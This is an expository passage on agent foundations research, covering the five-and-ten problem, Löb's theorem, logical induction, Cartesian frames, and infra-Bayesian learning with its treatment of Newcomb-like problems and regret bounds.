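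Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no mistake. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More time to think won't help, because a longer search is more certain to find the proof.

(Strictly, since the agent eventually stops searching, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine describes one that Andrew Critch devised for a related program, and lists as an open problem how long the search has to be.)

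The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2 that the agent might find a different proof first and act on that one, so it would have to prove that this won't happen. The objection doesn't affect the program above, because any proof that ends its search early makes it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. The objection does matter for a fairer program that looks for any proof about what the two actions pay and takes the better one. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the correct proof is very short. But if the universe runs a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

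A commenter replied to the post that the puzzle doesn't depend on any particular program. An agent comparing the two bills has to consider the case in which it takes the $5, which raises the question of what it could have been thinking in that case. Programmers can block this particular proof, for instance with a rule that the agent must take the $10 if it ever proves that it will take the $5, but the question remains. In Demski's later Troll Bridge puzzle, the same theorem leads to a related failure.

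Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find the proof it needs and cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs. Soares includes this result among MIRI's successes. Such self-fulfilling proofs are useful when they concern what two agents will do, although they are harmful when an agent relies on one to judge an option it then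 rejects.

### What the failure says about counterfactuals

The agent treats the logical implication "if $A=10$ then $U=0$" as though it meant "if I took the $10, I would get nothing". Once the agent's source code determines that it takes the $5, "the agent takes the $10" is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an embedded agent needs to reason sensibly about things that are logically impossible, which most existing theories of counterfactuals don't cover.

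Probabilities run into a similar problem. The usual way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely a good result $B$ is given the action $A$, but if the agent is certain that it won't take the action, the formula breaks down:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption. When their agent considers an action it assigns zero probability, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the one it thought it was in, and it has a prior over which universe that would be. With this definition, they can show, for example, that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that counterfactuals require assumptions, which the prior supplies here. The calculation now gives an answer, but whether that answer is sensible depends on the prior.

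An agent that is slightly unsure of what it will do avoids dividing by zero, but its answers can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and believes that only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could make it turn right. It expects that if it turned right it would be insane, with all the bad consequences of insanity, so it turns left. If this is the agent's only reason for turning left, something has gone wrong.

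Another repair makes the agent occasionally take each action, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each one pays. An agent that does this and estimates its payoffs by logical induction does learn to take the $10, according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. But it goes wrong in a variant where a predictor pays a large reward, say $100, to agents it expects to take the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 usually gets $105. When it takes the $10 at random, the predictor hasn't foreseen this and still pays the reward, so the agent gets $110. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, but once the predictor expects this, it stops paying the reward and the agent gets only $10 each time. The agent needed to know what happens when it is the kind of agent that takes the $10, but it learned from its random trials only what happens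 when it takes the $10 unexpectedly.

People find this much easier. Someone about to take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", which is an odd belief about the alternative but does no harm. Anyone looking at the problem from outside can see the right answer at once. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the person posing the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, and can swap in a different agent to see what happens. Most of the difficulty lies in making that division, and the agent inside can't make it in the same way.

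"Embedded Agency" uses the five-and-ten problem to show that confusion about "what would happen if" appears even when an agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum, so missing information can't be the cause. The paper isn't predicting that future AI systems will leave $10 bills on tables. It compares the work to science, where researchers follow what puzzles them, as opposed to engineering, where they work back from what a system must do. The five-and-ten problem supports the conclusion that several obvious definitions of "what would happen if" are wrong, but it doesn't establish that there is a single right definition to find.

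### How much of this comes before formalization?

Clarifying the concept before formalizing it doesn't mean much for the five-and-ten problem, which consists of two short programs and a theorem. In English, it is just a choice between two bills, and the trouble appears only when somebody writes the agent as a program.

Formal work can also show that a plausible diagnosis is mistaken. The spurious proof depends on a false "if" clause, so one might tell the agent to trust an implication only when its theory can't refute the "if" clause. Garrabrant once made an informal conjecture roughly along these lines, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which it fails. This agent takes action 2, but its theory can't prove that it won't take action 1, because a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.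 If the theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's proof search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get nothing. The claim that action 1 would yield nothing therefore meets the conjecture's standard, but it describes a case in which the agent's theory is inconsistent, so it isn't useful for evaluating action 1.

Logical induction, the largest formal result of this research, deals with uncertainty about facts one could in principle work out. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give $\varphi$ a probability of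 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the main obstacle as not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had instead listed things that good reasoning about mathematics should achieve. The paper collects seventeen of these criteria, some going back many decades. They can't all be satisfied together, although each sounds attractive. For example, no computable method can have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit and also approach certainty about "every number has this property" as it checks more and more numbers. Nobody could have learned this from intuition, because all three requirements seem desirable.

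The requirement that turned out to matter most treats beliefs as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 30% will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Philosophers had long argued that a rational person's prices should never let a bookmaker make a certain profit. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the other party doesn't can make such a profit, so only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this standard by considering only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably quickly.

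Their definition also has to say what making money means before anyone knows which statements are true. Let $W$ be any assignment of 1 (true) or 0 (false) to statements that fits what a slow theorem-prover has established by day $n$. If $c_n$ is the trader's cash (negative if it has spent more than it received) and $s_n(\varphi)$ is the number of shares it holds in $\varphi$, its holdings are worth

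$$V_n(W)=c_n+\sum_{\varphi}s_n(\varphi)\,W(\varphi).$$

The trader *exploits* the market if these possible values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed floor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also explains this definition. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, so no such trader can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's beliefs while risking only a limited amount.

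Suppose the reasoner prices both a statement and its negation at 30 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 60 cents, and since one of them must be true, the pair is worth $1. If the reasoner kept making mistakes like this forever, a simple program could collect 40 cents each time without risk. So the two prices have to approach a total of $1, even for statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Or suppose the reasoner keeps charging 30 cents for "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7". A trader that sells these shares pays out about one time in ten and gains 20 cents per share on average. It can do this indefinitely as long as it limits its open bets. If no fast method predicts the digits, the price has to move towards 10 cents.

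Garrabrant and colleagues then give an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any one trader, there are prices it can't exploit. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day, and sets each day's prices so that the big trader can't exploit them. They designed the algorithm to satisfy just two of the seventeen desiderata, that the method be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten others followed, including calibration and a reasoner's trust that its future beliefs will be better than its present ones.

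"Logical Induction" is an excellent example of Kosoy's pattern. It states a criterion as the desideratum and proves that some algorithm satisfies it, and the proof supplies the algorithm. So deconfusion is not an alternative to setting a precise target. Finding the target was a large part of the achievement here, because earlier researchers had many plausible targets and could not tell which was central. Soares values the result for much the same reason. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and by the time of the paper they could. He calls the paper an artifact of that change and cares less about its particular theorems.

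The algorithm itself is impractical because it wastes computing power, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it has no method for choosing which questions to work on. It also does little to solve the five-and-ten problem. One of the seventeen desiderata is that a reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible situations, as mathematicians do when asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's performance on this desideratum as interesting but unclear.

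*Cartesian Frames* (2021) formalizes the division between an agent and its environment. A Cartesian frame is a matrix whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's options, and whose entries are the outcomes. Suppose Emmy and a colleague want to move a table that takes two people to lift. If Emmy is the agent, the frame has two rows (she lifts or doesn't) and two columns (the colleague lifts or doesn't). If the pair is the agent, the frame has four rows (one for each combination of their choices) and one column. The same event, such as the colleague lifting, can thus belong to the environment in one frame and to the agent in another.

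Frames become useful when one can compare them. Let $C$ have options $A$ and environment $E$, and let $D$ have options $B$ and environment $F$. A *morphism* from $C$ to $D$ consists of a function $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and a function $h$ going the other way, from $F$ to $E$, such that

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

for every $a$ and $f$, where the dot and the star look up outcomes in the two tables. If there is a morphism from $C$ to $D$, then whatever the agent in $C$ can bring about regardless of its environment, the agent in $D$ can bring about too. In the example there is a morphism from Emmy's frame to the pair's but none in the other direction, which fits the fact that only the pair can make sure that the table moves. Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, so the framework comes with existing theory.

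It does not solve the five-and-ten problem, though. Somebody has to fill in the table, including the rows for options the agent never takes, and the agent with the two bills didn't know how to fill in those rows.

### Do such questions have answers?

Introducing an interview with Kosoy, Will Petillo said that everybody can join an informal discussion of what it means for an AI to have "goals" or "understanding", but he worried that people who disagree have only their intuitions to argue from. Kosoy told him that the danger from AI became real to her when she saw that she could represent values as a utility function and an agent as something that optimizes it. She could then give each term a rigorous meaning, and the argument was no longer "philosophical hand waving".

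Soares describes the same trouble in conversations about AI risk in 1998, which went in circles as people objected that the economy was already superintelligent or that one could just unplug the machine. He takes this as a sign that the participants lacked good concepts, and therefore as a reason to work on the concepts. The five-and-ten problem shows that precision alone isn't enough, since the agent's definition of a good action is completely precise and it still takes the $5. But the 1998 example doesn't answer Petillo well, because no theorem ended those arguments. Soares thinks people now discuss the subject more sensibly, but someone who still finds the old objections convincing could attribute that to a change of fashion. It is therefore hard to say how MIRI recognizes progress without a formal result.

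A more radical objection is that no theory will ever resolve puzzles like the one about counterfactuals. Nobody expects to prove how many grains of sand make a heap. "Heap" is a loose word, and the puzzle stops bothering people once they see this. "What would have happened if" may be loose in the same way. Its uses may be a collection of useful habits with no common core, in which case every exact definition will get some cases wrong.

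Demski and Garrabrant consider the view that counterfactuals are subjective and agents simply invent them. They partly accept it, saying we may be fooling ourselves if we think there are correct counterfactuals. But they don't think this removes the mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world do *something* when they make decisions, and it works. A person who calls counterfactuals a useful habit still has to explain what the habit is and why it leads people to take the $10.

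The question "What is infinity minus infinity?" dissolved only after Cantor had a theory that explained why it had no single answer and which related questions did. Deconfusion can therefore end with a puzzle dissolving rather than being answered. The objection is serious for MIRI only if its puzzles dissolve and no theory results.

*We are confused about agency*, an essay by an agent foundations researcher, takes its title from a phrase that people in the field often repeat. Its author thinks there is about a 65% chance that the phrase is simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already describe agents using many of the same concepts. On this view, agency resembles biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of mechanisms. What remains to be learned is more intricate than confusing. The author doesn't expect an elegant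 theory of agents with limited computing power, and would prefer researchers to work on narrower confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

Commenters replied that the standard theory of agents, expected utility maximization, has so many anomalies that a better one is probably waiting to be found, as relativity was before Einstein. The author answered that physics is unusual because most sciences don't replace one elegant theory with another. Another commenter responded to the comparison with life by arguing that biologists before Darwin could also have said that life was merely intricate, and they would have missed the most important idea in their subject.

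Neither analogy settles the matter, because we would need to know how research on agency turns out to tell which one fits. The five-and-ten problem gives the commenters some support, because such a simple choice shouldn't defeat so many definitions if the existing concepts are adequate. But it is easier to see how the essay's narrower questions relate to safety. The author advises against tackling agency as a whole, but makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who the author thinks are attacking the general confusion almost head-on and are good enough at it that they should continue.

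## Do counterfactuals and self-reference reduce to learning in a world the agent cannot fully model?

Kosoy thinks they largely do. In 2021 she told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that puzzles about agents that others can predict are a special case of non-realizability. If something in the environment predicts the agent, the agent can't fully predict it in turn, because each prediction would have to contain the other. The true environment is then missing from the agent's hypotheses.

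### Why the truth is missing

An embedded agent is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes it. A bigger computer doesn't help, because an agent that can handle larger hypotheses is itself larger and harder to model. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, as Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

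Kosoy describes a Bayesian agent with limited computing power as dogmatic. It considers only computationally simple hypotheses, so it is certain that the world is computationally simple, and no evidence can change a belief held with probability one. Bayesian learning can still work in *ergodic* worlds, which settle into a stable statistical pattern. But she told Filan that everything interesting in the real world happens before it settles.

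The trouble is easiest to see when two learners face each other. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each assumes that the other always shows the same side. It then makes sense for Alice to copy whatever Bob showed last. But a player who copies doesn't always show the same side, so Bob's assumption about Alice is false. If Bob also allows for copiers, he needs a plan that beats both them and players who always show the same side, and Alice hasn't allowed for that plan.

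Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may not belong to that class, in which case at least one player has to learn about an opponent outside their hypotheses. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a natural and general class that includes strategies that learn to do well against all its members.

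An earlier answer uses *reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "does this program print 1 with a probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such a program could ask about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half. The program then prints 1 with probability one half, and neither answer is wrong. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to define a class of environments that includes the ideal learners for that class.

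However, there are many reflective oracles, and the result requires all agents to use the same one. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A shared oracle can determine which side they both take, but drivers with different oracles may each predict the other wrongly and crash. Kosoy objects that somebody would have to coordinate the agents' designs in advance. She and Pathak still described the grain-of-truth problem as open in October 2026.

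### Hypotheses that leave things open

In *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework developed by Kosoy and Alex Appel, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For one coin toss, the set is an interval, such as "the chance of heads is between 30% and 45%". Statisticians and economists had used these *credal sets* for decades before Kosoy and Appel applied them to agents that learn from rewards and generalized them.

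The agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set and picks the policy whose worst case is best. If $\Theta$ is the set and $r$ is the total reward, the agent chooses

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in\Theta}\ \mathbb E_{\mu}[\,r\mid\pi\,].$$

Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits of which the agent can predict only half. Suppose every odd-numbered bit is 0, while the even-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. Before each bit, the agent may bet $1 on 0, bet $1 on 1, or pass. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses it. The agent's hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are certain to be 0, whatever happens to the even bits. Betting on 0 at an odd bit earns $1 under every distribution in this set. At an even bit, either bet loses $1 in the worst case, so the agent passes. Over 100 bits, it is certain to earn $50.

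Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't just average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself a single distribution, so it includes definite predictions about the even bits. It might treat them as fair coin tosses, for instance. If someone offers this Bayesian a bet on each even bit, winning $2 if the bit is 1 and losing $1 if it is 0, it accepts and expects to gain 50 cents each time. If the even bits are all 0, it loses $50 over the first 100 bits. The infra-Bayesian agent declines these bets. A Bayesian with more hypotheses would notice such a simple pattern, but someone who can predict its bets could still make it lose every one.

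This weakens realizability without removing it, because the true sequence still has to fit one of the agent's sets. An agent would normally consider many sets, such as "the odd bits are all 0" and "the odd bits alternate", and learn which of them fits. Regret also needs a new definition. The agent now competes with the best guarantee available to somebody who knows the right hypothesis $h$. If $h(a)$ is the set of distributions over outcomes that $h$ allows after action $a$, the regret over $T$ decisions is

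$$\text{regret}=T\,\max_{a}\min_{P\in h(a)}\mathbb E_{P}[r]\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

In the betting game the benchmark is $50, even if the even bits are all 1s and a bolder agent would have earned $100. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that if several of the agent's hypotheses are true, low regret requires it to match the best of their guarantees. But the agent doesn't have to combine those guarantees. An agent that considers "the odd bits are 0" and "the even bits are 1" as separate hypotheses is sure of only $50, unless it also considers the hypothesis that both are true.

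With such hypotheses, Alice can learn to play against Bob without a complete model of him. She can suppose that Bob may do anything within certain limits, and her guarantee holds even if he is cleverer than she is. But she has to accept a modest benchmark. For example, suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player may do anything, cooperating guarantees only 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the agent defects. To cooperate as FairBot does, it would need a hypothesis that links the other player's move to its own.

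### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, requires a link of this kind. A predictor that is never wrong, usually called Omega, has filled two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted both.

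*Causal decision theory*, which evaluates actions only by their effects, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed and the transparent one adds $1,000 to whatever is in the other. But agents who follow this advice leave with $1,000, while those who take only the other box leave with $1,000,000.

Worst-case reasoning alone leads to the same bad choice. If the prediction is unknown, the worst case is an empty opaque box, so taking one box guarantees nothing and taking both guarantees $1,000. This calculation ignores the fact that Omega is never wrong. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* explains how to include that fact. The state of the world contains Omega's prediction, which the hypothesis does not specify. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, that course of events stops and has probability zero. The probabilities can then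 add to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction.

The calculation uses losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the largest expected loss. The loss is the amount by which the agent falls short of $1,000,000. A contradiction has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the expected loss.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
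|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $0 | contradiction, counts as $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | contradiction, counts as $0 | $999,000 | $999,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box. A contradiction counts as the best possible result, so it never makes a policy's worst case worse. Kosoy and Appel first presented the idea in 2020 in terms of rewards, where an agent that contradicted the prediction went to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. This has the same effect, because an infinitely good outcome is never the worst case.

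The agent never has to work out what it would get by taking both boxes after Omega predicted it would take one, because the hypothesis excludes that combination. The agent also doesn't need to be told that the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is among those it considers, and it plays many times with low regret, it must converge to taking one box.

The same reasoning helps with the problem that the logical-induction agent failed, in which a predictor rewards agents it expects to take the $5 bill. Taking the $5 guarantees $105 and taking the $10 guarantees only $10, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes the $5. But in both puzzles the designer must give the agent a class of hypotheses that includes the right link between policies and outcomes. The agent in the original five-and-ten problem started without such a link.

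In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind and tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1, in which Omega can be wrong. If Omega is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 55%. The agent switched to one box at that threshold, which would be 50.05% with the original prizes. The agent knew the rules and Omega's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule but not its ability to learn the link between its choice and Omega's prediction.

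### Which predictors the construction can handle

*Evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, also takes one box. In Newcomb's problem, infra-Bayesianism coincides with a version of this theory that gives wrong predictions zero probability, but the two differ in other problems.

In *XOR blackmail*, there is a 1% chance that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. A blackmailer knows whether they have, and can also predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 in just two cases: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. An agent that pays receives the letter whenever its house is sound, so its average loss is

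$$0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$$

dollars. An agent that refuses loses $10,000 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because a payment would be good news about the termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, since these two averages are also its worst cases.

In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays makes $4,950 on average, and one that refuses makes nothing. Yet once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays. Its worst-case shortfall from $10,000 is $5,050 if it pays and $10,000 if it refuses.

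Counterfactual mugging also shows why convex sets alone are not enough. Kosoy told Filan that if an agent only updates each distribution in its set after an observation, it may abandon a plan that it rightly chose beforehand. The full framework therefore attaches a number to each distribution that records the expected reward from outcomes the agent's observations have ruled out. After heads, this number still includes the $5,000 that a paying agent could expect from tails, so the agent sticks to its plan and pays.

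The construction fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the large box when it is full, which earns $1,000,000. But suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both. The large box is then empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing contradicts Omega's prediction. The worst case for the best policy is therefore $1,000, the same as for an agent that would take both boxes, so an agent could have low regret in this model even if it saw an empty box every time.

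*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a condition, *pseudocausality*, that excludes such cases. Some optimal policy $\pi^*$ must be such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\text{if every history possible under }\pi\text{ agrees with }\pi^*,\text{ then }\pi\text{ is also optimal.}$$

The greedy agent violates the condition. In the only history possible for this agent, the box is empty and the agent acts as the best policy would, but its policy isn't optimal. If a problem meets the condition, policies that are optimal in the infra-Bayesian model become optimal for the original problem as the agent gives more and more weight to the future.

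A little noise also fixes the transparent version. If Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, an agent with the best policy will eventually see a full box, take it alone and contradict the false prediction. The chance that this prediction goes uncontradicted for 500 rounds is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

Kosoy first told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves all of these paradoxes, then corrected this to a very large class of them. The correction was needed, as the transparent-box problem shows. Functional decision theory, which MIRI researchers developed, gives the right answer even on that problem, but the infra-Bayesian theory is precise enough to run as code in a learning agent.

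### Removing the privileged viewpoint

In all these models, the agent still receives observations through one channel and acts through another. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy discussed with Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, removes these channels. Each hypothesis covers both the whole physical world and the outputs of various programs. A calculation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from the program would have meant a different physical state. In this sense, a calculator that shows 391 after someone enters 17 × 23 is running a multiplication, but a stone next to it isn't.

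The agent knows its own source code, so it can work out where in the world its program is running and what follows from each possible output. If there are several copies, its choice applies to all of them. Its goals concern which programs run and what they output, so it can care about things it never observes. But the theory restricts these goals so that, roughly, the agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. This fits human values poorly, because most people think it would be better if some experiences had never happened.

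*Turing reinforcement learning*, another of Kosoy's proposals, deals with uncertainty about mathematical facts, as does the logical induction of Garrabrant and colleagues. It puts a computer in the agent's environment. Running a program is an action, and the program's output is an observation. An agent that is unsure about a distant digit of $\pi$ can compute it, or examine many earlier digits and learn that it can find no useful pattern. Hypotheses can also connect the computer with the rest of the world, for example "tomorrow's weather will resemble the output of this simulation". No agent can predict the output of every program, so a hypothesis has to leave most outputs open, as a hypothesis in the betting game did with the even bits.

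### What Kosoy and her colleagues have proved

The regret bounds of 2024 to 2026 concern much simpler agents. Kosoy's master's thesis on bandits, where actions have no lasting effect, led to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm sets a small city's traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are unknown constants. But residents choose between beach and cinema unpredictably, depending on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the two averages but not how residents choose.

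Kosoy proves that regret after $N$ days grows no faster than $\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the algorithm runs for 10,000 days instead of 100, the bound on its total regret rises about tenfold, and the bound on its average regret per day falls to about a tenth of its value at 100 days.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that a hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, and only through linear equations. This excludes hypotheses such as "This button pays at least 60% of the time", which is an inequality. Kosoy found that simple problems of that form often have poor regret bounds. The theorem's bound also gets worse if the equations' solutions meet the space of possible outcomes only near its edge, because a small error in an equation can then greatly change which outcomes it allows.

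Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any repeated decision in an environment that may remember the agent's past actions and react to them. They count an agent as learning if its regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p<1$. Whether this is possible depends on how much reward the agent must risk to tell its hypotheses apart. The agent can learn if it can forecast well enough and this amount falls fast enough as the remaining differences between hypotheses shrink. If the amount falls too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound.

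To make the forecasts, Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market, and they cite Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction as one of their inspirations. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the market's forecasts conflict with that hypothesis. A further bettor profits if the market is too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept making a profit would end up with more than all the money, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't go on conflicting with a true hypothesis. With $n$ hypotheses, the total forecasting error stays below

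$$\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 0.7 to this limit.

Appel and Kosoy then apply the theory to agents whose actions do change the state of the world, as long as the world restarts after every episode, so that no trap lasts. With $S$ states, $A$ possible actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the regret is at most about

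$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. The new one is still weak for worlds of any size. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that the best guarantee is at most 1 per episode, which means that regret can never exceed $T$. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the bound falls below $T$ only after a billion episodes. Nor is the algorithm efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$.

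In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy drops rewards and probabilities to study prediction alone. Her hypotheses assign a set of possible labels to each situation. In a file of Python code, for example, "2=" must be followed by another "=", while "2==" may be followed by "3" or "x" but not by "#". The learner also predicts a set. If $x$ is the situation, $y$ the label that appears, $\alpha$ the learner's set and $h^*$ the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

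$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner therefore makes a mistake if it leaves out the actual label, or if it includes one that the true hypothesis excludes. Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes in $N$ rounds either stays below a constant, grows as $\sqrt N$ or grows in proportion to $N$, depending on the class of hypotheses. The $\sqrt N$ case doesn't occur in the classical theory, where each situation has one correct label.

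Ambiguous hypotheses can make learning much slower. A classical learner with 1,024 hypotheses needs at most 10 mistakes to find the right one. Kosoy describes a class of 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses for which even the best learner may make 1,023. The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that there is no noise. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a related game in which the learner predicts a single label and several may be correct. It compares learners that see one correct label, learners that also find out whether their prediction was wrong, and learners that see all the correct labels.

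### Feasible computation and rich environments

At first, none of the bandit results came with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy wrote in *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* that this was probably just because nobody had worked one out yet. She and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a special case in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball.

The learner uses an ellipsoid to represent the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. It picks the action whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner is optimistic at first. If the outcomes of an action lie outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it to include them. It can do this only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, and between enlargements the chosen action does nearly as well as the learner expected.

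In Kosoy and Pathak's own version, the learner repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds before checking, and its regret grew as $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to $\sqrt T$ with a learner that checks after every round and stops as soon as it has enough evidence. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from on the order of 10,000 to on the order of 1,000. No algorithm can do better than $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

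Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so computer scientists believe it then has no efficient algorithm. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is a serious limitation, because finite lists are so common. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts the treatment of a patient who may have any combination of three symptoms. There are eight possible outcomes, so the efficient algorithm doesn't apply. Kosoy and Pathak also show that learning can be hard even when finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy.

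Aryal and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how caution affects an agent's performance in practice. Their agents chose between two buttons that gave a reward 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better button also had some chance of causing a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agent started with a fixed probability that it was. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian thought only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophic loss in 65% of runs, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian. Given the correct figure of 99%, the Bayesian did just as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian knew this, its median regret was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian, which kept avoiding a button that was nearly always safe. Regret here has its original meaning, so an agent can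 meet its worst-case benchmark perfectly and still have high regret.

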